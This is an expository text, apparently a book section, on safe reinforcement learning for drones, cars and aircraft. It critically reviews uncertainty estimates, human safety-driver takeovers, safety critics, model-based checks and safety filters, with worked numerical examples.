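A single network outputs a probability even for an image unlike anything in its training data, with no sign that the probability may be wrong. Kahn and colleagues used several networks and treated disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. *Bootstrapping* trains each network on its own random sample of the recorded pieces, drawn with replacement, so that some pieces appear more than once and others not at all. The networks tend to agree where there is plenty of data and disagree where there is little. Kahn and colleagues also used *dropout*,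 which switches off a random selection of a network's units each time it makes a prediction. Repeating the prediction gives a spread of probabilities from one network with little extra computation, though dropout tends to underestimate the uncertainty.

The cautious estimate of the collision probability is

P = L(mean + λ × standard deviation)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the scores, and λ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The cost of a plan is then

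cost = task cost + w × P × speed²

where w is the weight on collisions. The standard deviation has to go inside L because L hides disagreement between extreme scores. Scores of −10 and −4 are far apart, but they correspond to probabilities of 0.00005 and 0.02, which both look safe.

Suppose the mean score is −4, λ is 2, w is 1, and the drone should fly at 1.6 metres per second, so the task cost is |speed − 1.6|. (The values of λ and the target speed come from the real drone experiment. The others are made up.)

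| Standard deviation | P | Cost at 0.4 m/s | Cost at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, familiar surroundings | 0.05 | 1.21 | 0.12 |
| 3, unfamiliar surroundings | 0.88 | 1.34 | 2.25 |

In familiar surroundings, the drone flies at its full 1.6 m/s. In unfamiliar ones, the cost function is lower at 0.4 m/s than at 1.6 m/s, and lowest at about 0.57 m/s, where a collision has an eighth of the energy of one at full speed. Without the uncertainty term, P would be 0.02 in both settings, so the drone would fly at full speed in either.

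Kahn and colleagues first tested this on a simulated drone that had to fly past a pillar at 0.5 m/s. Each run consisted of 20 rounds of 20 flights, and they repeated each setting five times. With λ at 0, the drone eventually flew at close to the target speed, but it collided at high speed during training. Raising λ made the collisions slower and less frequent. It also slowed learning, and with large values the drone never reached its best performance.

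To check whether the drone was just flying more slowly everywhere, Kahn and colleagues replaced the uncertainty estimate with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 worsened the drone's performance without making it safer. A constant of 100 made the drone much safer, but it performed poorly. General caution therefore could not explain the benefit of the uncertainty estimate.

Raising the collision weight w without accounting for uncertainty didn't reduce the number of collisions either. The example suggests that a larger weight has little effect when the network wrongly estimates the risk to be almost zero. With P at 0.02, a tenfold increase in w raises the cost of flying at 1.6 m/s to 0.46, still far below the 1.23 for flying at 0.4 m/s.

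Kahn and colleagues then tested the method on a Parrot Bebop 2, a small camera drone, which had to fly around one obstacle. Each run began with the same six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes, followed by five rounds of five flights from four starting positions. The software counted each of the pilot's takeovers as a collision. They made five runs with λ at 0 and five with λ at 2. The cautious version, with λ at 2, had substantially fewer collisions, particularly fast ones, but it learned more slowly and its final performance was worse. They suggest this may be because the uncertainty estimates were too high or because the planner got stuck, with nothing encouraging it to try better options.

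The results for the model car were weaker. In each run it drove for about 15 minutes over ten rounds, and each setting had only two runs. Accounting for uncertainty reduced crashes above 0.6 m/s by 13%, which could easily be chance with so few runs. By the end, both versions still hit something in just over 30% of their drives.

### Letting a safety driver end the mistake

A full-sized car has too much kinetic energy for this approach, even at low speed, so a person has to intervene before its mistakes cause collisions.

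Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a small electric car to follow its lane on a private road, using one camera and readings of its speed and steering angle. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the rollout ended when the safety driver took over, so the total reward was essentially the distance driven without help. This reward requires no map and no measurement of the car's position in its lane.

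The algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), trains two networks, a critic and a policy. The critic estimates the total future reward of an action, and training adjusts the policy's actions in the direction that raises that estimate. DDPG can reuse recorded driving data many times, so it needs much less driving on a real car. To explore, the software adds random noise to the steering and speed commands. The safety driver can anticipate the car's movements more easily if the noise stays small and quickly returns to zero, but the car then explores less.

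Kendall and colleagues also trained a network to compress the camera images. With the compressed images, the policy learned to drive the 250-metre road in 11 rollouts, which took 15 minutes and covered 195.5 metres. It needed no takeovers in the test. A policy that learned directly from the pixels took 35 rollouts and 37 minutes and still needed one takeover. A car that only drove straight needed 11 takeovers.

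This was the first time anyone had trained a full-sized car with deep RL, according to Kendall and colleagues, but the conditions were very forgiving. Exceeding 10 km/h ended the rollout, and the team discarded rollouts in which they met other drivers. They had also chosen the algorithm's settings in a simulator beforehand, so the 15 minutes don't include all the trial and error. The 250-metre test was also so short that a policy needing a takeover every 83 metres on average would still have a 5% chance of completing it without one.

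Kendall and colleagues' policy learns from a takeover that something went wrong, but not what the driver did about it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, use both. Their method, H-DSAC, has no reward function:

1. When the driver takes over, the software stores the driver's action along with the action the policy proposed in the same situation.
2. A critic learns to give the driver's action a value of +1 and the policy's action a value of −1.
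3. For all recorded steps, including those without a takeover, the critic also learns to match the discounted value of the step that followed.
4. The policy shifts towards actions with higher values.

Step 3 extends the driver's judgement to situations in which nobody intervened. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, an action that leads one second later to an action the driver rejected gets a value of about −0.9, until the policy learns to choose the driver's action instead of the rejected one.

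Li and colleagues first tested H-DSAC in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The table compares H-DSAC with PPO, DSAC (the RL algorithm it builds on) and HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person decides when to take over.

| Method | Total steps | Steps driven by a person | Collisions in training | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,000,000 | 0 | 45,120 | 44% |
| DSAC | 1,000,000 | 0 | 7,440 | 77% |
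| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 34,900 | 56 | 30% |
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 | 83% |
| Person throughout | 50,000 | 50,000 | 23 | 97% |

H-DSAC had about a twelfth as many collisions per step as DSAC. It still had 32 collisions, but the person driving alone had 23, and supervised training is only as safe as the supervisor. The finished policy averaged 0.31 crashes per test drive, so it was far from ready to drive without a supervisor.

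An unmanned vehicle trained on campus roads at Tianjin University for 100,000 steps, at ten steps a second. Li and colleagues give the duration as about two hours, though that many steps at that rate would take 2.8 hours. Takeovers were frequent for the first 10,000 steps, then declined. They rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the training began to include pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete the route without help. It also drove a route it hadn't trained on, getting past a stationary vehicle and through a busy intersection.

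That is much closer to ordinary driving than an empty private road. But Li and colleagues show the takeover rate only as a curve and don't say how many test drives they made, so the results show that the policy can drive the routes but not how reliably it does so. The policy also relied on separate software to detect obstacles and convert them into 240 distance readings.

Siegert and colleagues used a simpler signal on their racing car. The operator holds down a button while the policy drives, and the policy loses 10 points when the operator releases the button. It loses 16 points for a collision. At the car's maximum speed, the policy earns 20 points for progress in one step of a twentieth of a second, so each penalty is less than the reward for one such step. Most of the incentive to avoid the penalties probably comes from the progress the car loses afterwards.

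The policy trained on four tracks for 40 to 60 minutes in total, then had 15 minutes to adapt to a fifth, where the floor had 30% to 39% less grip. In earlier work on the same kind of car, this had taken 82 minutes. Afterward, all three trained policies were faster than the best classical controller, averaging 10.44 seconds per lap against 10.97, but their lap times varied about twice as much.

To keep the network adaptable, the software resets units that contribute little to the network's output. It also keeps some data from earlier driving in the training set. When Siegert and colleagues started on the new track without any of that data, the car was driving as badly as it had early in training within moments. A safety operator therefore has to stay alert even when the car has just been driving well.

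Siegert and colleagues had considered using an automatic safety filter from earlier work, which hands control to a conventional controller when the car points too far from the racing line. But the filter wouldn't react if the car slid out of a corner while still pointing along the line, whereas the operator could recognize the slide. They report that the car needed only occasional interventions after the first few minutes, but they don't give a count.

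### What the driver's attention costs

A safety driver has to watch all the time, even if they rarely take over. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the person drove for 30% of the steps but also had to pay attention during the other 70%.

As the policy improves, the driver also has to supervise for longer to give each correction. At 30 km/h, a policy that needs a takeover every kilometre needs one every two minutes, while a policy that needs one every 1,000 km needs one every 33 hours. It is hard to stay alert for that long with nothing to do. Kendall and colleagues acknowledge that the training signal weakens as interventions become rare. A collision penalty is ineffective for the same reason, since collisions are also rare.

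Speed makes this harder. In the one second a driver might need to react, a car travels 2.8 metres at 10 km/h and 14 metres at 50 km/h. At higher speeds the driver therefore has to take over earlier, before it is clear whether the policy would have recovered on its own. Taking over early need not harm the learning, as Kendall and colleagues found in their simulator that ending rollouts early led to a better policy.

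Human supervision doesn't scale to the amounts of experience used in self-play. Supervising Sisask and colleagues' 630 years of simulated driving would take about 2,800 people working full-time for a year. Supervision is practical when a policy already drives reasonably well and has to adapt to a new vehicle or road surface, as in the last 15 minutes of the RoboRacer experiment. One person could supervise several vehicles, but each vehicle would need to predict its own failures early enough to call for help.

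### Predicting failure with a safety critic

A safety critic tries to make that prediction. To estimate Q(s, a), the risk of taking action a in situation s, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, use the update

Q(s, a) ← 1 if s is a failure, and otherwise γ · Q(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The estimate for each step thus depends on the next one, so a recorded failure gradually raises the estimates for the actions that led to it.

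The SQRL method has two phases. In the first, the policy and the critic train together where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator or on a slow robot. In the second, the policy learns a new task while the critic restricts what it may do. At each step, the software draws several actions from the policy, discards those whose risk the critic estimates to be above a limit ε, and picks one of the rest. If none is below the limit, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk.

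In the first phase, SQRL picks actions just below the limit so that the critic learns where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies. The critic also has to estimate the risk for a policy that will keep within the limit. If it learned from the poor policy at the start of training, it would rate even careful actions as dangerous, because that policy usually crashed soon afterwards.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL only in simulation, and not on a car or drone. A four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 m/s then learned to walk at 0.4 m/s. It fell in about 5% of its attempts, a third as often as without the critic. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent took the bridge when the limit ε was 0.2 and went the long way round when it was 0.05. The limit therefore gives the engineer some control over risk.

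They also prove that every policy will respect the limit during the second phase, but the proof needs four assumptions:

- The critic's estimates are correct.
- The first phase covered all the situations and actions that occur in the second.
- An action either cannot lead directly to a failure or does so with a probability above ε.
- In every situation that isn't yet a failure, some action leads to another that isn't.

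The third assumption rules out very unlikely accidents, which are the main concern for a car that already drives well. The fourth is too weak to give much assurance at high speed. A car travelling at 100 km/h, 5 metres from a wall, has not yet failed and will not fail in the next tenth of a second, but no action can prevent the crash.

Another problem is that the discount factor γ lowers the estimated risk of later crashes. With γ at 0.9 and ten steps a second, a crash that is certain to happen in five seconds appears as a risk of 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, which would pass a 5% limit. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the figure to 61%, but estimates over a longer horizon are usually harder to learn.

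*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses errors in the critic by making it overestimate risk. It reverses the idea behind CQL, the offline method that lowers value estimates for actions missing from the recordings. In recorded situations, training raises the critic's risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for the recorded actions. New actions therefore get high risk estimates until the vehicle has tried them.

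The limit on each action also depends on how training is going:

ε = (1 − γ) × (permitted failure rate − failure rate in the last round)

If γ is 0.99, the permitted failure rate is 3% and the recent failure rate is 1%, then ε is 0.0002. The software draws up to 100 actions to find one whose risk is below this limit. If it finds none, it takes the least risky action it has drawn. This always happens when the recent failure rate exceeds the permitted one, because ε is then negative.

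Unlike SQRL's guarantee, Bharadhwaj and colleagues' guarantee allows for errors. With high probability, the failure rate of a new policy is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

χ is the permitted failure rate, and ζ is the error from measuring the old policy's failure rate on a limited number of rollouts. Δ is how much the critic overestimates risk, δ is the limit on how far one update may change the policy, and ε_C is the largest average difference that the new policy's choice of action makes to the risk in any situation.

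The last term contains the same factor, 1/(1 − γ)², that makes the bound for constrained policy optimization loose. If γ is 0.99, δ is 0.01 and ε_C is 0.1, the term comes to 140, although a probability can't exceed 1. The overestimate Δ would have to be about 1.4 to cancel it. The formula still shows why small updates and pessimistic estimates help.

In five simulated tasks, including a car that had to avoid traps, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. When Bharadhwaj and colleagues also tried setting the permitted failure rate to zero, the agents still failed quite often at first because the critic was inaccurate. It took about 500 rollouts of up to 500 steps for the average failure rate to drop below the limit. At ten steps a second, that could be almost seven hours of driving. A critic that learns only from failures can't prevent the first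 ones, so a developer should train it in a simulator before using it on a vehicle.

### Trying each policy in a learned model first

A safety critic judges one action at a time. A developer can instead check a whole policy before the vehicle runs it, using a model of how the vehicle moves. A Gaussian process is a natural choice because its predictions become less certain away from the recorded data. PILCO, a method from 2011, uses such a model to find good policies from very little experience. The safety check adds a step between finding a policy and running it:

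1. Fit the Gaussian process to recorded states, actions and next states.
2. Search for a policy that does well in the model.
3. Simulate the new policy in the model many times and calculate how often it leaves the permitted states, for example by flying too close to a wall.
4. If this happens too often, reject the policy and search again with a stricter penalty.
5. Otherwise run the policy on the vehicle, add the new recordings to the data and refit the model.

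Suppose a drone must stop before a wall, and the recordings contain stops from speeds of up to 3 m/s. For a policy that flies at 3 m/s, the model predicts that the drone will stop 1 metre from the wall, with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of hitting the wall is 0.003%. Another policy flies at 6 m/s. The model again predicts a gap of 1 metre, but the standard deviation is 0.8 metres because there are no recordings at that speed. The probability of hitting the wall is about 11%, so a limit of 1% allows the first policy and rejects the second. The drone can then practise at slightly higher speeds until there is enough data to judge the faster policy.

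The check can also limit how bad the failures are. SAMBA (2020), for example, combines a Gaussian process with a tail-risk constraint on the safety cost.

The developer has to limit the probability of failure over a whole rollout. A policy with a 0.1% chance of failure at each of 150 steps can have a 14% chance of failing during the rollout. Even a limit of 1% per rollout allows an average of two failures in 200 training flights.

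The guarantee also depends on the model describing everything that matters. A Gaussian process can work well with a dozen measured quantities, but a camera image has thousands of pixels. Kendall and colleagues note that PILCO's strong results came from observing the state of the system directly. The standard calculation for a Gaussian process takes about 1,000 times longer with ten times as much data. The approach therefore suits a drone in a room with motion capture much better than a car in traffic.

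### Where the estimates are weakest

All these predictions have to be accurate in unfamiliar situations, where there is the least data to learn from. An estimate that is accurate on average may still be wrong there, because familiar situations dominate the average.

Kahn and colleagues' drone had to decide in real time, so it used only 5 bootstrapped networks instead of the 50 used in simulation. Even if the networks were completely independent, a standard deviation calculated from five scores would typically be off by about 35%. In the earlier example, if the five scores happened to have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3, P would be 0.12 instead of 0.88, and the drone would fly into unfamiliar surroundings at its full speed of 1.6 m/s.

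More networks would reduce this sampling error, but they can all make the same mistake. If none of the recordings includes a glass door, no random sample of them does, so all the networks may predict that the corridor behind the glass is clear, and their agreement would be misread as low uncertainty.

The conservative critic has a similar gap. Its training raises the estimated risk of unfamiliar actions only in situations already in the recordings, so it isn't guaranteed to overestimate the risk in a new kind of situation. Srinivasan and colleagues leave unfamiliar inputs to future work.

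A Gaussian process depends on an assumption about how quickly the vehicle's behaviour changes as its speed or surroundings change. If the drone brakes much less effectively above 5 m/s, a model that assumes gradual change may predict a standard deviation of 0.3 metres instead of 0.8. The estimated probability of hitting the wall then drops from 11% to 0.04%, and the faster policy passes the check.

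Estimates that are too high cause less damage, but they can prevent learning, because a vehicle that avoids everything unfamiliar never collects the data that would show the unfamiliar things were safe. Kahn and colleagues describe such a robot as "perpetually scared", and this may have happened to their real drone.

A developer can test for these errors before relying on an estimate, for example by leaving an entire building, type of obstacle or range of speeds out of the training data. The developer then checks whether the estimated uncertainty or risk rises in those conditions before the vehicle gets too close to stop. If it doesn't, the vehicle needs a low speed limit, a soft hull or an attentive human there, regardless of the estimate. The test covers only the kinds of unfamiliar conditions that the developer thought to leave out.

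## Checking the policy's actions before they are carried out

A safety critic learns from experience which actions are dangerous, so it is least reliable in new situations. An engineer who knows how a vehicle brakes and turns can calculate much of this instead. A *safety filter*, also called a shield, uses such a calculation to check every action:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the state that the action would lead to.
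3. If that state is in the *safe set*, the vehicle carries out the action. The safe set is a set of states from which some available control keeps the vehicle out of danger indefinitely.
4. Otherwise the filter substitutes a backup control, such as full braking, or the safe action closest to the proposed one.

If the vehicle starts in the safe set and the predictions are right, it never leaves the set, however bad the policy is. A limit on average cost is a much weaker guarantee because it permits some collisions.

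### A filter for braking

Suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stopped lorry. Its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it by 6 m/s². To stop, it needs

v × delay + v²/(2 × braking) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 26.25 m

The filter checks an action ten times a second, and the car covers 1.5 metres between checks. When the car is 30 metres from the lorry, the policy proposes to hold the car's speed. That would leave 28.5 metres, so the filter allows it. It also allows the next step, to 27 metres. Another step would leave 25.5 metres, which is too little to stop in, so the filter brakes and the car stops 0.75 metres from the lorry. If the filter had checked only for a collision in the next tenth of a second, it would have braked far too late to prevent one.

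On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car by only 4 m/s², so it needs 35.6 metres to brake. A filter set up for dry roads calculates correctly but assumes stronger braking, so it doesn't apply the brakes until 27 metres. That is about 9 metres too late, and the car hits the lorry at 30 km/h.

### Finding the safe set

One formula is enough for a car braking in a straight line. More complicated vehicles need other methods, and each has its own conditions.

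A shield can use a *discrete model*, which divides the possible states into a finite number of cells and lists where each action may lead. The computer first deletes the cells that represent crashes. It then deletes any cell from which every action may lead to a deleted cell, and repeats this until no such cells are left. Suppose a car moves up to three squares per step and can reduce its speed by one square each time. If it has a speed of three and two free squares ahead, it can brake to two and use up both squares, but its next move will take it at least one square further, into the obstacle. The computer therefore also deletes the cell for the car's starting position and speed.

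A discrete shield works only if its model includes every possible outcome of each action. It also quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Dividing each of the 13 numbers in a quadrotor's state into ten intervals produces ten trillion cells, so discrete shields are better suited to choices such as whether to change lanes.

*Reachability analysis* does the same for continuous motion. It calculates V(x), the smallest margin from danger that the vehicle would ever have, starting from state x, if it used the best possible control against the worst disturbance within stated limits. The safe set is every state with V(x) ≥ 0. The filter lets the policy act while V is well above zero and takes evasive action when V approaches zero. This safe set is the largest possible, so the filter intervenes as late as it can. But the usual way to calculate V also needs a grid, so it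 can't be used for most vehicles with many state variables.

A *control barrier function* h(x) is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. If the vehicle's state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control, the filter accepts u only if

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero, so the vehicle may approach the boundary quickly from far away but can't cross it. If the policy's control fails the test, the filter finds the closest control that passes.

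For the car on a dry road, ignoring the brake delay, h can be the distance to the lorry minus v²/12. With α(h) = γh, the inequality limits the acceleration a to

a ≤ 6 × (γh/v − 1)

At 15 m/s and 30 metres from the lorry, h is 11.25. If γ is 1, the acceleration limit is −1.5 m/s², so the filter brakes gently well before an emergency. As h falls to zero, the limit tightens to full braking, −6 m/s². If γ is 2, the limit at 30 metres is +3 m/s², and the car may still accelerate. A larger γ therefore makes the filter intervene later and brake harder.

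Finding a valid h is the difficult part. For h to be valid, the vehicle must be able to produce, at every state in the safe set, some control that satisfies the inequality. The h above is valid because full braking always satisfies the inequality.

A *predictive filter* uses MPC, which removes the need to find h. At every step, it searches for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the policy proposes. The sequence must also respect all the limits for a fixed number of steps and end in a small terminal set, where a simple controller can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely, for example by hovering. The filter needs a model with a known upper bound on its errors, a certified terminal set and enough computing power to finish before the next command is due.

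Cars also have to allow for other drivers. If a filter allowed for everything they could possibly do, the car would never join a road. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, instead sets limits on what a driver may reasonably expect from others. Its minimum gap behind another car is

gap = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at v_r, takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a in that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car travels at v_f and brakes no harder than B. With both cars at 15 m/s, ρ at 0.5 seconds, a at 2 m/s², b at 4 and B at 8, the gap is 25.7 metres. If the gap gets shorter than this, the rear car has to brake. RSS has similar rules for sideways gaps, right of way and places where someone may be hidden.

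If everyone followed the RSS rules and the limits were right, there would be no collisions. Other drivers do break the rules, so a car that RSS keeps from causing a crash can still be in one. Setting the limits also means deciding how cautious to be. Lowering B from 8 to 6 shortens the gap to 21 metres, which is too short if the car in front brakes at 8.

### Filters on fast drones

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train a quadrotor to fly between obstacles with a depth camera. They trained it without a filter and added one in service. Let r be the drone's position relative to the nearest obstacle point that the camera has detected, R a safety radius, and B = |r|² − R². The drone controls its acceleration, which affects only the second derivative of B, so the filter uses a *high-order*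 barrier condition:

B̈ + α₁Ḃ + α₀B ≥ 0

One dot means a rate of change, two dots mean the rate of change of that rate, and α₁ and α₀ are positive constants tuned by hand. Of the accelerations that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's. This takes about 0.09 milliseconds.

The table shows how often the drone reached its goal in simulation, over 400 flights for each entry.

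| Target speed | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.8% |
| 5 m/s | 94.0% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 52.3% | 75.0% |
| 9 m/s | 37.3% | 47.5% |

The filter helped at every speed, but a quarter of the flights at 7 m/s still failed. Some failures may not have been collisions. Zhang, Lei and colleagues think that at 3 m/s the drone more often got stuck, partly because the filter's corrections cancelled its forward motion.

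The inequality can also fail to prevent a collision if the drone is approaching too fast when the obstacle comes into view. Suppose, for illustration, that α₁ and α₀ are both 4, R is 0.5 metres, and the drone is flying straight at a branch at 7 m/s. The camera has to detect the branch from about 7 metres away. If the branch appears at 1 metre and the drone keeps its speed, the left side of the inequality is 98 − 56 + 3 = 45, so the filter doesn't intervene. The 98 is positive because the squared distance would grow again once the drone had passed through the branch.

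A real drone made ten flights at each of three speeds through each of four indoor obstacle courses. Every flight through the two easier courses succeeded. At 7 m/s, nine out of ten flights succeeded in the third course and eight out of ten in the hardest. Outdoors, a policy trained with fewer obstacles and a higher speed limit averaged 7 m/s for more than 35 metres through a forest. The real-world tests compared the drone with a conventional planner but not with the same policy without its filter, so the evidence for the filter itself comes from simulation.

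The drone also flew among moving obstacles, which were absent from its training. It succeeded in 64 of 100 simulated flights, and most failures involved obstacles approaching from the camera's blind spots. A real drone completed all ten flights past an obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents a way to find a safe set for a vehicle with many state variables. The method first trains a *backup policy* to return the vehicle quickly to a small region of steady flight. A state counts as safe if the backup policy, simulated from that state, reaches the region within a fixed time without breaking a limit. Only the small region and its simple controller need a proof, because the filter simulates the backup policy afresh at every step. The filter applies the barrier inequality at points along the simulated path. A better backup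 policy gives a larger safe set, which leaves the main policy more freedom.

In a test of this method, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling. The learned backup policy could recover from 69% of states near the ceiling, compared with 36% for a hand-designed one. In 10,000 flights with the learned backup, the drone never went above the ceiling. Its typical position error was 0.59 metres, compared with 1.34 metres with the hand-designed backup. A Lagrangian method kept the drone below the ceiling in 59% of flights, and ordinary RL with a high penalty did so in 99.9%.

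All of this took place in simulation, and the proof requires a known model of the vehicle with no random disturbances. A perfect score in a simulator that uses the same model mainly confirms that the method works as designed. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain physics, real hardware and limits based on camera images to future work.

### Choosing only certified controllers

The policy doesn't need a filter if it can choose only from controllers that are all safe. In Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, a simulated quadrotor's policy picks one of 81 controllers every tenth of a second. An engineer has shown in advance that all 81 keep the same quantity from rising above a limit:

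V(z) = zᵀPz

Here z lists the drone's errors in position, speed and so on, and the matrix P weights them. When V reaches the limit, every controller holds it steady or reduces it. The drone therefore stays within the limit whatever order the policy picks the controllers in, even when it picks them at random during training.

The controllers must share the same P because two controllers that are each stable on their own can make a drone unstable if the policy switches between them at the wrong moments. An earlier version, *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), certified each controller separately, so its proof didn't rule out this instability. It tested four ways of choosing controllers in 40 simulated flights each, and none of the flights was unsafe.

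The newer policy had an average hovering error of 10.9 millimetres, compared with 13.3 when one controller from the middle of the library was always used. Both remained safe in every simulated flight when the sensor readings were 60 milliseconds late. A policy trained on another library, whose controllers had no shared certificate, was safe in only 2% of flights. That library also included more aggressive controllers, which tend to cope badly with delay, so the missing certificate may not explain the difference. The certificate doesn't cover delays in any case, and at 100 milliseconds no policy was safe.

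The certificate also limits only the drone's errors relative to its planned path, so all 81 controllers will follow a path that goes through a wall.

### Filtering during training

A developer can add a filter after training, as Zhang, Lei and colleagues did, or use it from the start of training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared the two approaches on a Crazyflie, a small research quadrotor, using a predictive filter and policies trained with PPO. The quadrotor had to fly a figure-eight slightly larger than the allowed space, so following the path perfectly would have taken it out of bounds.

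The table shows four of their versions in simulation. The highest possible total reward was 250.

| Training method | Training steps outside the limits | Test reward with filter | Test reward without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, penalty for breaking limits | 67.0% | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 1 | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |

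Policies trained without a filter did worse once one was added. They kept choosing actions that would exceed the limits, and the filter's repeated corrections can make a vehicle oscillate, which engineers call *chattering*. Policies trained with the filter learned to fly within the limits and needed far fewer training steps, although each step took about five times as long to compute.

The filter didn't quite eliminate violations in training because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let it exceed the limits slightly when it couldn't find a solution. There were no violations in the final simulated tests with the filter on.

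The 31 in the table shows how a policy can come to depend on its filter. Suppose a car is about to reach the point where the filter must brake at −6 m/s². Whether the policy proposes to accelerate at +3 or to brake at −6, the filter brakes at −6 and the policy receives the same reward. The policy therefore has no way to learn that accelerating was wrong, and if someone then switches the filter off, the car accelerates into the lorry.

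The remedy is to subtract a penalty for each correction:

reward − α × (proposed action − action carried out)²

With α at 1, the penalty is 81 points for accelerating now and zero for braking. With PPO, the software also has to record the action the policy proposed, not the filter's substitute, because the gradient changes the probability of the policy's own proposals. In the Crazyflie study, raising α from 1 to 10 removed the drop in average reward that occurred with the filter off. Results still varied widely between flights, and every policy broke the limits at least sometimes without its filter.

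In five flights each on the real Crazyflie, the best policy trained with a filter averaged 316 out of a possible 375, compared with 264 for the policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty for breaking limits. But the policy trained with just the penalty averaged 312, so on this simple task most of the improvement didn't require a filter during training.

Yun and colleagues later found a larger difference. When they added their filter only after training, the simulated drone was always safe, but it followed the loop 41% to 45% less accurately. When they trained with the filter and then removed it, no flight was safe.

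Zhang, Lei and colleagues instead penalized the policy during training for approaching obstacles too fast, and left its actions uncorrected. The policy learns some caution this way, but it can still crash during training. That may be good enough for a policy trained in a simulator. A vehicle that has to learn in the real world needs the filter from the start, along with a penalty for corrections so that the policy doesn't come to depend on the filter, which could fail. The developer can check for dependence by running the frozen policy in a simulator without the filter. Frequent large corrections in service are another warning sign.

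### On the road and in a fighter jet

Waymo says its separate, AI-based onboard validation layer checks every path the driving policy proposes against traffic laws and hard limits based on physics. If a path would break a limit or risk a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". The company considers this check essential for driverless operation because it is difficult to understand how a single network turns sensor data into steering.

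The layer uses techniques from RL and generative AI, so at least part of it is learned. It is therefore not a filter with a mathematical proof, although its fixed physical limits may resemble such a filter. In its account, Waymo doesn't report how often the layer intervenes, how often it is wrong, or whether it has its own perception system. If the layer relies on the same detections as the policy, it could approve a path into something missing from those detections.

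The US military has flown learned policies on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to test autonomous software. The policies learned air combat through "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon research agency behind the programme, reported some differences from simulation but no major problems after the policies' first flights in late 2022.

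According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to flying nose to nose with a crewed F-16. The aircraft came within 610 metres of each other at 1,900 km/h, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second.

The team wrote safety algorithms for the policy and added fail-safes. According to DARPA, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight (Breaking Defense, 2024). Safety pilots on board could also disconnect the policy independently, but DVIDS, the US military's media service, says they never had to during the dogfights. These results are encouraging, but 21 flights are far too few to establish a low failure rate.

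*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), by other researchers, gives more detail about filters for this aircraft. In simulation, a neural network trained by RL flew an X-62A towards another aircraft, and a barrier filter made the X-62A turn away. The simulator used a model fitted to flight-test data. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, so its backup control has to be a manoeuvre it can continue safely.

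A barrier filter has also flown on the real aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that its filter completed all 14 planned tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits. Because a human was flying, the tests show that the filter can work on a real jet, but not how it handles a learned policy's mistakes.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft in formation with another. As further precautions, the test team would fly only in daylight, plan every scenario in advance and run it in simulation first. If anything unforeseen happened, the human pilots in both aircraft would take over and end the test.

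### How much the guarantee is worth

The main objection to safety filters is that the strength of their guarantees depends on how accurate the underlying model and perception are. The wet road is one example, and the drone studies contain several others. Tsai and colleagues' certified controllers failed when sensor readings arrived late, and Zhang, Lei and colleagues' filter couldn't react to obstacles that the camera hadn't detected.

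The largest error that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured in their model of the real Crazyflie was 0.127. Because the measurements included many outliers, they set the filter's upper bound on the error at 0.052, the average plus three standard deviations. This is a reasonable choice, but it means the mathematical guarantee did not strictly apply to the real drone.

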